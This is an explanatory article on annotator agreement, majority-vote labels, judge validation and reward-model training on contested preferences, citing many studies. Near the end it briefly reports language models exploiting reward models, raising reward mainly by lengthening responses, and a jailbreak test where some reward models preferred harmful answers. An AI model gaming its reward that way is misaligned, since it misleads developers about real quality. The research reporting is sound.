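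When the correct labels aren't known, agreement is most useful if the guidelines are sound. For example, if raters are asked whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g, the guideline fully defines the target, and raters who apply it correctly will be right. High agreement then mostly shows that they understood the instructions and paid attention. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the labels are correct if the guideline is only a proxy for the target, such as an instruction to prefer the longer response.

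Artstein recommends using agreement studies to explore patterns in the data, not just to accept or reject a labeling scheme. Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking only the items on which two raters disagree and testing whether one rater's labels predict the other's. If they do, the disagreements contain a pattern that a model could learn. This test can reveal that one rater habitually confuses two categories, but it can't detect a mistake that both raters make. If both believe that a glass of wine at bedtime improves sleep, they will choose the same bad advice, and the test will leave that item out because they agreed on it.

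## Majority labels and the supposed human ceiling

Many developers who use majority votes as gold labels also treat the rate of agreement between annotators as the best score a model could reach. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, a paper on evaluating models that may outperform people, describes both practices as rules of thumb that researchers fall back on when they can't observe the true labels.

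### What a majority vote estimates

A majority vote estimates the most common opinion in the population that the raters represent. The vote gives the correct answer only if the question has one, most of that population knows it, and the panel is large enough to reflect the majority's view. Barbara Plank raises the first condition in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, objecting that the usual practice of minimizing variation assumes that a ground truth exists.

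Small panels often fail to find even the most common opinion. In the population described earlier, 90% of people prefer the same response on half the pairs and only 60% do on the other half, so two people agree 67% of the time. A majority of three randomly chosen raters will pick the more popular response on 97% of the lopsided pairs, but on only 65% of the close ones. The gold label would therefore be the less popular response on more than a third of the close pairs. With 25 raters, this would still happen on 15% of them.

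A larger panel reduces this sampling error but can't correct an opinion that most people share. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* proves that when a hidden factor influences all the judges in a panel of models, some methods of combining their votes remain worse than the best possible method, no matter how many judges the developer adds.

Majority labels also represent some annotators much better than others. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compared each annotator's labels with the majority labels for the same items. For the emotion "disgust", Cohen's kappa was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 annotators. For sentiment, agreement was similarly low for about a third of the annotators, more than 450 people. Some of the low values for disgust may only reflect how rarely people use that label, because kappa falls when one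 label dominates. But the comparison may also make the majority look more representative than it is, because each annotator's own vote helped decide the majority.

Counting a rater's own vote can greatly raise her measured agreement with the majority. In the population above, a person matches a majority of three that includes her on 83.5% of pairs, but a majority of three other people on only 70%. A researcher who compares a model with human raters therefore has to leave each person's own vote out of the majority used to score her. Otherwise, a model that scores 81% would look worse than a typical person, even though it predicts the majority much better.

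### Why agreement between people is not a ceiling

A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, so the rate of human agreement is not a ceiling. If two people agree on only 67% of pairs, a model could still agree with each of them more often than that. One person's choice is a poor prediction of another's because it includes her own departures from common opinion, which a model can leave out.

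Suppose a predictor always picks the response that more people in the population prefer. Its picks don't have to be based on why people prefer that response, or on whether they are right.

| Compared with | One person | Predictor of the more popular response |
|---|---|---|
| One other person | 67% | 75% |
| Majority of 3 others | 70% | 81% |
| Majority of 9 others | 72% | 87% |
| Majority of 25 others | 73% | 92% |

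The predictor beats a person in every row, and its advantage grows with the size of the panel because a larger panel's majority vote more often matches the popular side. A person could never score above 75% here, however many people voted, because she takes the less popular side on a quarter of the pairs.

This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Let *m* be the gap between the shares of people who prefer each response, so that *m* is 0.8 for a 90/10 split and 0.2 for a 60/40 split. On that pair,

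two people agree with probability (1 + m²)/2

the predictor matches one person with probability (1 + m)/2

Since *m* lies between 0 and 1, *m*² is never larger than *m*. A model that can identify the popular side therefore always scores at least as high as the rate of agreement between people, and scores higher unless every pair is either unanimous or evenly split.

The real limit on how often a model can match single labels is the average share of people who choose the more popular answer, which is 75% in this example. The agreement rate alone is not enough to calculate this limit. Agreement of 67% is compatible with a limit anywhere from 67%, if every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, to 79%, if every pair has the same split. The limit also applies only to a model that has no information about who is judging. If people's tastes are stable, a model that had learned each rater's taste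 could score higher.

The predictor may still be less accurate than a person because, like a very large panel, it repeats every mistake that most people make. If the popular side were wrong on all the 60/40 pairs, the predictor would be right on 50% of pairs and an average person on 65%. Its higher agreement with people's labels would then mean only that it predicted popular opinion more consistently than one person does.

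*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) tested the ceiling claim with simulations. In the simplest one, two annotators sorted items into two classes. Each item had one numerical feature, and the higher it was, the more likely an annotator was to choose the positive class. Both annotators labeled the same 100 test items, and each labeled half of a separate set of 1,000 training items. The researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on the combined training labels.

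Averaged over 100 runs, Cohen's kappa was 0.16 between the annotators and about 0.35 between the model and an annotator. The model's kappa was higher because it always chose the more likely class for each item, while the annotators sometimes chose the other one. A model that chose randomly for each item, picking each class as often as people do, would have agreed with the annotators only as often as they agreed with each other.

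Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic. They gave the annotators different thresholds for the positive class, varied how random their choices were, and hid from the model a second feature that the annotators used. The model still did better than the annotators under a broad range of conditions, even when the annotators differed from one another, but it needed a reasonably good description of how they made their decisions. A model that misses most of what matters to people will do worse than they do, which may be why the ceiling seemed real when models were weaker.

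Agreement did predict the model's performance to some extent, with a correlation of 0.48 across runs in the simple simulation. So low agreement is a reason to expect low scores against the same labels, even though it doesn't set a maximum.

Richie and colleagues report that 20 real systems, described in six earlier papers, had already agreed with annotators more than annotators agreed with each other. But researchers kept claiming that human agreement is a ceiling on model performance, and some acted on that claim. When models reached the level of human agreement on existing tests of how related two words are, Hill and colleagues treated this as a reason to collect new ratings for the SimLex-999 benchmark. If agreement is not a ceiling, the older ratings might still have distinguished better models from worse ones.

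UltraFeedback, a preference dataset from 2023, shows how much a model's apparent agreement with people depends on how researchers combine the human labels. In *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 64,000 prompts and had four models answer each one. GPT-4 then scored the four responses together, from 1 to 5, for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Its preferences matched those of single human raters 59.7% of the time and the majority of three raters 68.6% of the time.

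GPT-4's answers were the same in both comparisons, so the extra 8.9 points came entirely from combining the human votes. Neither figure shows whether GPT-4 was a better judge than a person. Knowing how often a fourth rater matched the same majority would help, but even a rate well below 68.6% would show only that GPT-4 was closer to the majority opinion.

Combining the models' votes has a similar effect. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with human coders who had labeled the same texts in groups of three. Krippendorff's alpha between models and people rose by 0.08 on average when the researchers used the majority of the human coders, and by 0.07 when they used the majority of the models instead. Both majorities contain less individual scatter than single labels. Comparing a model's agreement with a majority to the agreement between individual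 people is therefore unfair, because the model's advantage may come from the voting.

### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

A fairer comparison scores the model and a person against the same other people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea into a statistical test for deciding whether a language model may replace human annotators. It requires at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items that several of them have labeled. The procedure has five steps:

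1. Set one annotator aside. For each item she labeled, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as she did, and the share who gave the same label as the model. (For numerical ratings, the researchers use the size of the error instead.)
2. Calculate how often the model's share was at least as high as hers, and how often hers was at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
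3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the annotator's figure, because human labels cost more. Then use a paired t-test to check whether the model's figure is significantly higher than what is left.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests at once.
5. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of annotators against whom the model won. If it is at least 0.5, the model passes.

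Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models, using four prompting methods. On nine of ten datasets, at least one model passed with at least one method. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which are now old, so newer ones would probably pass more often.

The test avoids the mistake of comparing a model with the majority but each person with other individuals. But Calderon and colleagues designed it for cases without gold labels, so it uses the other annotators' collective answers instead. Given enough items, the predictor of popular opinion would pass the test even if popular opinion were wrong.

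Calderon and colleagues recommend comparing models by the average advantage probability, which is the model's figure from the second step averaged over all annotators. They describe it as the probability that the model's labels are as good as or better than those of a randomly chosen annotator. It is hard to interpret because ties make it high even for a useless judge. In the population from the table, with three annotators, the predictor of popular opinion would score 97%, an additional human rater 90%, and a judge who flipped a coin 75%. On a two-way question, the coin often ties with the annotator by giving the same label. When it gives a different label, the other two annotators often disagree with each other, which also produces a tie.

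The test itself is less vulnerable, because it also counts ties in favor of the human annotator. Her figure against the coin-flipper would be about 92%, 17 points higher than the coin-flipper's. But an allowance of 0.2 would more than cover that gap, so the coin-flipper would pass with a few thousand items, though rarely with 100. Passing with a fixed allowance is weaker evidence when the items are more contested.

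*AltRA-Test* (2026) changes the procedure partly to deal with this. It repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item, replaces one of them with the model's label, and checks whether the mixed panel agrees less than an all-human panel. The permitted drop in agreement depends on how much the people disagree. The paper recommends the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2 on a chance-corrected scale, since below that level there may be no shared opinion for the model to preserve. This is sensible, although a predictor of popular opinion would pass the new test too.

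The new test also doesn't need the same people to label every item, which makes it easier to use on ordinary datasets. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 annotators judge only 10 pairs each, too few for a separate test against each person. It therefore treated the winning rate as uninformative and used the advantage probability instead. A coin-flipper could score 75% on that statistic, so readers need to know what a person or a random judge would have scored on the same pairs.

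### When more than one answer is reasonable

A majority vote also hides cases where a single rater finds two answers acceptable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of asking for a rating. In a forced choice, the rater must pick one option, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". With a response set, the rater marks every option she considers reasonable, which may be both.

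The same forced choices can come from very different opinions. Suppose 40 out of 100 raters call a comment toxic and 60 call it not toxic. Perhaps every rater thought only one answer was reasonable, in which case 40% accept "toxic" as a reasonable answer. Or perhaps half of the 60 thought either answer was reasonable and picked "not toxic" only because they had to choose, in which case 70% accept "toxic". A developer who removes any comment for which most raters accept "toxic" would keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second. Collecting more forced choices, however many, would not reveal which case it was.

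This can lead a developer to choose the wrong model as a judge, because people and models may have different habits when they have to pick one of two reasonable answers. Suppose 100 comments are ambiguous and 100 are clear. On the ambiguous ones, most people say "not toxic" when forced to choose. Judge A has the same habit, while Judge B always says "toxic". On the clear ones, A is right about 80 and B about 95.

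| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the majority label, ambiguous comments | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Matches the majority label, clear comments | 80 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Overall match with forced choices | 90% | 47.5% |
| Overall match if both judges and people mark every reasonable answer | 90% | 97.5% |

The last row assumes that both judges recognize the ambiguous comments as ambiguous. A developer using majority labels would choose A, although B makes fewer mistakes.

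Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters on 11 rating tasks, using eight commercial language models as judges. For each way of measuring agreement with human raters, they selected the judge that scored best and checked how well it did two practical jobs. One was content filtering, where the judge should allow and remove the same items as the raters. The other was estimating how common a property is, such as toxicity in a chatbot's output. Judges selected by the usual method, agreement on forced choices, performed as much as 30% worse than judges selected with response sets.

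That loss is a maximum, because its size depends on an assumption about the raters. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to model the raters' response sets. They varied the probability that a rater who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic".

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, gives a detailed example with five models as judges on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments rated for toxicity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always ranked first by agreement with the majority label. The table gives the share of comments on which each of two judges would have made the same decision as the raters.

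| Assumed share of "not toxic" raters who would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

In the fourth row, the selected judge, Sonnet, scores 34% lower than Mistral Small, which was the earlier version's main result. But Sonnet scored higher whenever the assumed share was 20% or less. Mistral Small's rise from 6% to 100% also suggests that the comments were unusually contested. If its verdicts stayed the same throughout, it must have flagged at least 94% of the comments as toxic, and the raters' decision must have changed on 94% of them. The score of a judge that flags nearly everything therefore depends heavily on what is assumed about the human raters.

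The study therefore gives good evidence that the usual method can select a poor judge, but not that it usually does. Whether it usually does depends on how often people would accept a second answer, which a developer could find out by asking them.

### Distributions, response sets and their cost

One alternative to majority labels is to keep the whole distribution of votes, but estimating it accurately for a single pair takes many raters. If the true share is 60%, an estimate from 25 raters has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, which is too wide to reliably distinguish it from an even split. With 100 raters, the margin is about 10 points. A budget of 3,000 labels would cover 1,000 pairs with three raters each, 120 pairs with 25 raters each, or 30 pairs with 100 raters each.

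Developers don't always need such accuracy for each pair. Suppose a model predicts the share of people who will prefer the first response, and developers score it by the squared difference between its prediction and one person's choice, counted as 1 or 0. On a 60/40 pair, the average penalty is 0.24 for a prediction of 60% and 0.40 for a prediction of 100%. Over enough pairs, even one label per pair is enough to identify the model that predicts the distributions better. Developers need the larger panels only to find out which particular pairs people disagree about.

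Response sets can provide more information from each rater. If one rater marks both options, the developer learns that the item is ambiguous to that rater. Guerdan and colleagues recommend first trying a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option, which could make sets unnecessary. In the earlier version's simulations, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for selecting a judge as three forced choices without it. The reduction in ratings may be smaller in practice, because the simulated raters followed the instructions consistently, while real raters may use "tie" to avoid a difficult decision and may disagree about what counts as reasonable.

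If an extra option isn't practical, Guerdan and colleagues recommend response sets and a score based on the share of people who accept each option. Developers with a large dataset of forced choices can collect both kinds of rating on a small sample and use them to estimate how forced choices relate to response sets in the rest. This would replace the assumed percentages in the Civil Comments table with measured ones at modest cost. The sample has to resemble the rest of the data, since people may accept a second answer more often on some topics than on others.

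A developer with distributions or response sets still has to decide what share of raters must accept a label before acting on it. A children's website might remove any comment that at least 20% of raters consider toxic, while a forum for political debate might wait for 80%. Guerdan and colleagues treat this cutoff as a policy decision. Anyone who filters comments by majority label has set the cutoff at one half, perhaps without considering whether that suits the site.

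## What reward models learn from contested labels

In the Bradley-Terry model, which most developers use to train reward models, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on their scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The probability is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

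### Splits and majority votes

During training, the penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If a share *p* of raters chose A, the average penalty is lowest when the model's predicted probability for A is *p*, so the best difference in reward between A and the other response is ln(p / (1 − p)).

| Raters who prefer A | Best difference with every label kept | Best difference with only the majority label |
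|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | As large as possible |
| 60% | 0.4 | As large as possible |

A majority vote gives both pairs the same label, "A is better", and the penalty for that label keeps falling as the model scores A further above B. In practice the difference in scores stays finite, because developers stop training early and the same model has to fit many other pairs.

Similar pairs also affect each other's scores. Suppose a dataset contains many pairs with a 60/40 split that the model treats as similar. If one rater labels each pair, about 60% of the labels favor the more popular kind of response, and the fitted score difference is 0.4. If each label is instead the majority vote of three raters, the share rises to 65% and the difference to 0.6. With 25 raters, the difference is about 1.7. The more votes a developer collects per pair while keeping only the winner, the more the reward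 model overstates the popular preference.

Even a correct reward difference is ambiguous, because a difference of zero can mean either that people are evenly split over which response is better or that everyone considers the two a tie.

### Whether reward models notice disagreement

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models learn to predict smaller differences when raters are divided. They trained models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They trained some on majority labels and others on every rater's label as a separate example. They tested the models on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

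On MultiPref pairs where no rater rejected the majority's choice, the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels gave its preferred response an average probability of 79%, compared with 67% for the model trained on all labels. On pairs that most raters called a tie, the averages were 66% and 58%. Training on all labels therefore made the model less confident, even where raters agreed.

The researchers also trained reward models to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 helpfulness scores. For models trained on combined scores, the predictions for two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a preference, 0.86 when they agreed on a tie, and 1.22 when they diverged. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward models treat diverging pairs much like agreed ones, though these averages put diverging pairs about halfway between agreed preferences and ties. But the difference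 was larger, at 1.34, when some raters significantly preferred one response and others the other, even though a model should be least decisive on those pairs.

Zhang and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a model detects such pairs. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair of the other kind. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For ordinary reward models, the researchers took a smaller difference in scores as a sign of disagreement.

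They compared these with distributional reward models, which predict a range of opinions about each response. One version predicts a mean and a variance for each response's score, which also gives a distribution for the difference between two scores. The researchers divided that distribution into ties (within 0.5 points of zero), slight preferences (0.5 to 1.5 points) and significant preferences (over 1.5 points). They trained the model to match the predicted share of each label to the share of raters who chose it. Another version predicts how likely each score from 1 to 5 is, and treats a response as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely.

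| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probability of each score | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional model improved on Bradley-Terry's AUROC by about 0.16 on each dataset, although its accuracy on HelpSteer2 was about two points lower. A model with an AUROC of 0.65 still ranks a contested pair and an agreed-upon pair in the wrong order about a third of the time. A developer who used such a model to remove contested pairs automatically would also remove many that raters agreed on.

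A reward model that predicts annotator disagreement may be useful for finding examples that people should inspect. Zhang and colleagues used one to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. They read the 50 prompts it rated most divisive and found that 21 involved a disagreement over whether to comply or refuse, and 8 were underspecified. Counting the same two categories in 50 random prompts would show how much the ranking helped.

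### How a reward model combines different people

A rater's choice can depend on information the reward model never receives, such as her income, identity or mood, or the instructions she followed. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this information hidden context. It proves that when hidden context affects the labels, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the share of people who would choose it over an alternative, averaged across the alternatives.

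The fitted scores rank responses by average win rate, because each response's predicted average win rate matches the observed one and a response with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate. The proof assumes unlimited data in which raters compare every pair of responses equally often.

Their example is a chatbot that advises college applicants, most of them from high-income families. Most users would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, but the information matters a great deal to the few who need it. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes, and each response benefits them as follows:

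| Response | Benefit to a high-income student | Benefit to a low-income student | Average benefit | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Application deadlines | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Pell Grant | 0 | 20 | 4 | 0.2 |

The Pell Grant response has the highest average benefit but gets the lowest reward, because a preference label doesn't record how strongly a student prefers a response. If the grant information were worth only 3 to a low-income student, every student would make the same choices as before, but its average benefit would be 0.6, the lowest of the three. No training method could tell these two cases apart using only the comparisons, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the problem is general.

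Borda count can also overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. B has a Borda count of 0.7 and A has 0.6, so B gets the higher reward even though most people prefer A to B. Without C in the dataset, A would win. The larger group could also make A win by pretending to prefer C to B, so raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

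Not all disagreement causes these problems. If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit. Random slips might roughly meet this condition, but differences in income clearly do not. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that giving more weight to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and Borda count avoids doing this.

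One study tested a distributional reward model on an Anthropic dataset in which raters chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the more harmless one in others. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a chatbot to give a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both.

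The researchers then trained a distributional model on both kinds of label and scored each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution, a very low estimate. This reduced the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on the helpfulness labels was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. Without this cautious scoring, the distributional model's rate was 32.1%, worse than the standard model's. The benefit therefore came from penalizing responses whose value was in dispute. The researchers measured only which answers the reward models preferred and did not use those models to train a chatbot.

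### Discarding contested pairs

Developers often remove contested pairs before training, as Wang and colleagues did for the HelpSteer datasets. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested the effect on pairs of summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 study, some of which had votes from 22 people. Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: the pairs with the highest agreement, the pairs with the lowest, pairs with a range of agreement similar to the whole dataset's, and a random sample. They trained a reward model on each set, then used each reward model to train a small summarization model.

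The set with a range of agreement levels produced the most accurate reward model on 1,267 randomly chosen test pairs. It also led to the best summaries by ROUGE, a group of scores that measure how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. The lowest-agreement set did worst on both. The highest-agreement set produced a good reward model, but training against that model did not raise two of the three ROUGE scores.

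The lowest-agreement set predictably did badly, since a pair with an 11–11 vote has no majority to learn from. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that the highest-agreement set did less well than expected because raters agree most when one summary is obviously worse, and a model may learn only superficial lessons from such pairs.

They also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table shows rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model.

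| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

If these differences are real, a developer who cares mainly about factual consistency might keep only the agreed pairs, while one who wants coherent and relevant summaries should keep some contested ones. But Gooding and Mansoor acknowledge that the random sample had nearly the same mix of agreement as the range. The large gap between those two sets on factual consistency, 0.69 against 0.35, must have come mostly from something other than agreement, such as which pairs were in each set. The random sample also had the highest average across the four criteria. The study is good evidence against training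 only on highly contested pairs, but weaker evidence that a range beats high agreement. It also kept all four sets the same size, whereas a developer who discards contested pairs usually has less data left.

A developer can also keep contested pairs but give them less influence. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, asked a language model to judge each training pair ten times and used the split as an estimate of human disagreement. They then changed the training objective to require a score difference up to one point larger when the ten judgments agreed. For testing, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. On 106 pairs whose prompts had several good answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On 44 pairs with a single correct answer, the correlation stayed at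 0.80. The gain is small for so few pairs, and estimates from three people are a weak substitute for a survey.

More recently, Cui, Huang and Abeynayake (2026), in *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision*, combined several text classifiers to predict how annotators would divide over whether a text was abusive, hateful or otherwise offensive. Their method reduced the error in the predicted probabilities by 40 to 78%, depending on the method they compared it with, and remained competitive at predicting the majority label. It can either encourage or suppress differences between the classifiers, and the researchers chose between these by testing on separate data rather than always preserving disagreement. These results don't show whether a chatbot trained against a similar reward model would behave better.

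### Whether accuracy predicts the trained model's behavior

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, with mixed results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results after training.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder test made mostly from prompts written by real users, and checked it against two uses of a reward model. In the simpler use, best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, with 16 responses per prompt, the average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with best-of-N results on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions.

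When Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, the results were much less predictable. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse because they were built on a different model from the one being trained. Training a reward model on different prompts also hurt results. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good results, and advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

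Most of the benchmark tests whether a response is correct, and Malik and colleagues deliberately avoided ordinary preference labels because those labels are subjective. The 0.87 correlation is therefore weak evidence about contested labels. One part of the benchmark covers questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A reward model does well on this part if it gives the right answers similar scores, all clearly higher than those of the wrong answers. Scores on this part were less closely related to the other results, which Malik and colleagues attribute to having no similar task among their tests.

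Best-of-N sampling depends only on which response scores highest, but reinforcement learning also depends on how much the scores differ. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely when it scores above the language model's current average. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the scores of likely responses are too close together, learning is slow even when the reward model ranks every response correctly.

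Razin and colleagues tested whether a perfectly accurate reward model can still improve a language model slowly. They used a small language model and treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. To make the perfectly accurate reward model, they shrank the differences between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. At first, it improved the language model more slowly than others that ranked only 59 to 66% of the language model's own responses correctly. Across six reward models, improvement after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores and −0.28 with accuracy on those responses. The negative correlation isn't typical, because the researchers built one of the six to be accurate but slow. With longer training, the less accurate reward models stopped helping sooner and could make the language model worse.

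Slow learning may be desirable when people are divided. A reward model that has correctly learned a 55/45 split gives the two responses similar scores, so training does little to push the language model toward either. Training the reward model on majority labels widens the gap between the scores, which would move the language model faster toward the more popular response. A developer who judges reward models only by how quickly they improve the average score could therefore choose one that exaggerates the majority's preferences.

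A reward model's accuracy can be a poor guide to how much it will improve a language model, even when raters don't disagree. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with 13 reward models each and used ArmoRM to measure both the reward models' accuracy and the language models' improvement. The correlation between accuracy and improvement was below 0.4 and sometimes negative.

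A reward model's accuracy may be a poor predictor of how much the language model improves because some errors do little harm. If a reward model ranks a bad response above a good one but still scores the bad one below the language model's current average, training usually won't make the bad response more common. An error can even help, for example by giving a low score to a mediocre response that the language model would otherwise keep producing. Shang and colleagues devised a measure of accuracy that ignores errors where the bad response still scores below average. It usually predicted improvement better, but its correlation with improvement was still below 0.4.

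Two reward models with similar accuracy can also have opposite effects on the language model being trained. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models that had similar results on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both training runs, but the language model kept getting better at tasks such as coding and science in one run, while its performance collapsed in the other.

Reward models differ in how easily a language model can exploit them. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making responses longer, while training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable. Length is also a common cause of disagreement between raters, and a reward model that turned their divided opinions into a firm preference for longer responses would be easy to exploit.

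A reward model's accuracy may be more informative when the test labels resemble its intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared 17 reward models by using each to train a language model. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while accuracy on CARE, a benchmark of cultural awareness, explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models predict individual users' preferences, also reports that its scores track later performance more closely than other benchmarks' scores do. Each paper evaluates its own benchmark, so independent tests would be valuable. Even so, labels from people who want something else can hardly show that a reward model suits a particular group of users.

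## Why human and synthetic supervision are hard to compare

Labels made by models are very cheap. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, paid about $100 for 50,000 comparisons by GPT-3.5 and $720 for 2,000 comparisons by people, so each human comparison cost about 180 times as much. A developer choosing between the two wants to know how much quality the cheaper labels give up. Researchers usually try to find out in one of three ways:

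1. **Comparing labels.** They score both sets of labels against human gold labels for the same items.
2. **Comparing reward models.** They train a reward model on each set and count how often each one picks the response that people chose in new pairs.
3. **Comparing assistants.** They train a chatbot on each set and let a judge, either a person or a model, choose between the chatbots' answers.

Comparing labels presupposes that the gold labels are right, which majority votes may not be.

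Comparing reward models requires the same assumption about the test labels, and also that those labels favor neither training set. But the same pool of raters often produces both the human training labels and the test labels, so a reward model trained on the human labels scores higher for sharing those raters' biases.

Comparing assistants doesn't require gold labels, but the judge's preferences have to match the developer's. A judge who likes long answers will favor whichever labels produced an assistant that writes them. The result also depends on how the developer used the labels in training, so it doesn't measure the quality of the labels alone.

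### How the best source can come last

Suppose one response in every pair really is better. Most people choose it on 80% of the pairs, but on the other 20%, a stylistic feature such as a confident tone leads most people to choose the worse response.

Three sources label the pairs. An ordinary rater matches the majority on 75% of the pairs of each kind, and a model matches it on 90%. A careful expert, who ignores style, is right on 85% of each kind.

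| Source | Matches the majority | Is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rater | 75% | 65% |
| Model | 90% | 74% |
| Careful expert | 71% | 85% |

On the misleading pairs, anyone who matches the majority is wrong. The model is therefore right on 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of all pairs. The expert matches the majority on 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 15% = 71%.

The expert ranks last when scored against the majority label and first when scored against the truth. The ordinary rater and the model stay in the same order under both standards, because they differ only in how consistently they follow the majority opinion, which is usually right. Scoring against majority labels is misleading when a source disagrees with the majority mainly where the majority is wrong.

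The expert is more accurate than the model once the majority is wrong on more than about 6% of pairs, but the model scores higher against majority labels however many of these misleading pairs there are. A developer who removes raters for disagreeing with their colleagues, as HelpSteer2 did, might remove this expert.

Training doesn't solve the problem. A reward model that had perfectly learned the majority's taste, including its preference for a confident tone, would score 100% on majority labels, compared with 80% for one that had perfectly learned the truth.

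### Comparing labels with labels

Bansal and colleagues found that, on summaries of Reddit posts, people agreed with each other 69% of the time and GPT-3.5 agreed with people 63% of the time. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the rates were 70.1% and 72%. GPT-3.5 therefore looks worse than a human rater on the first dataset and slightly better on the second, but neither result shows whose choices were better.

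The result can also depend on which people the researchers ask. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, trained and outside raters agreed with each other on 70% of 209 pairs. On a separate set of 85 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the trained raters 64% of the time and with the outside raters 44% of the time. GPT-4 would therefore look much better to a developer who asked the trained raters, but these figures don't show that either group was right.

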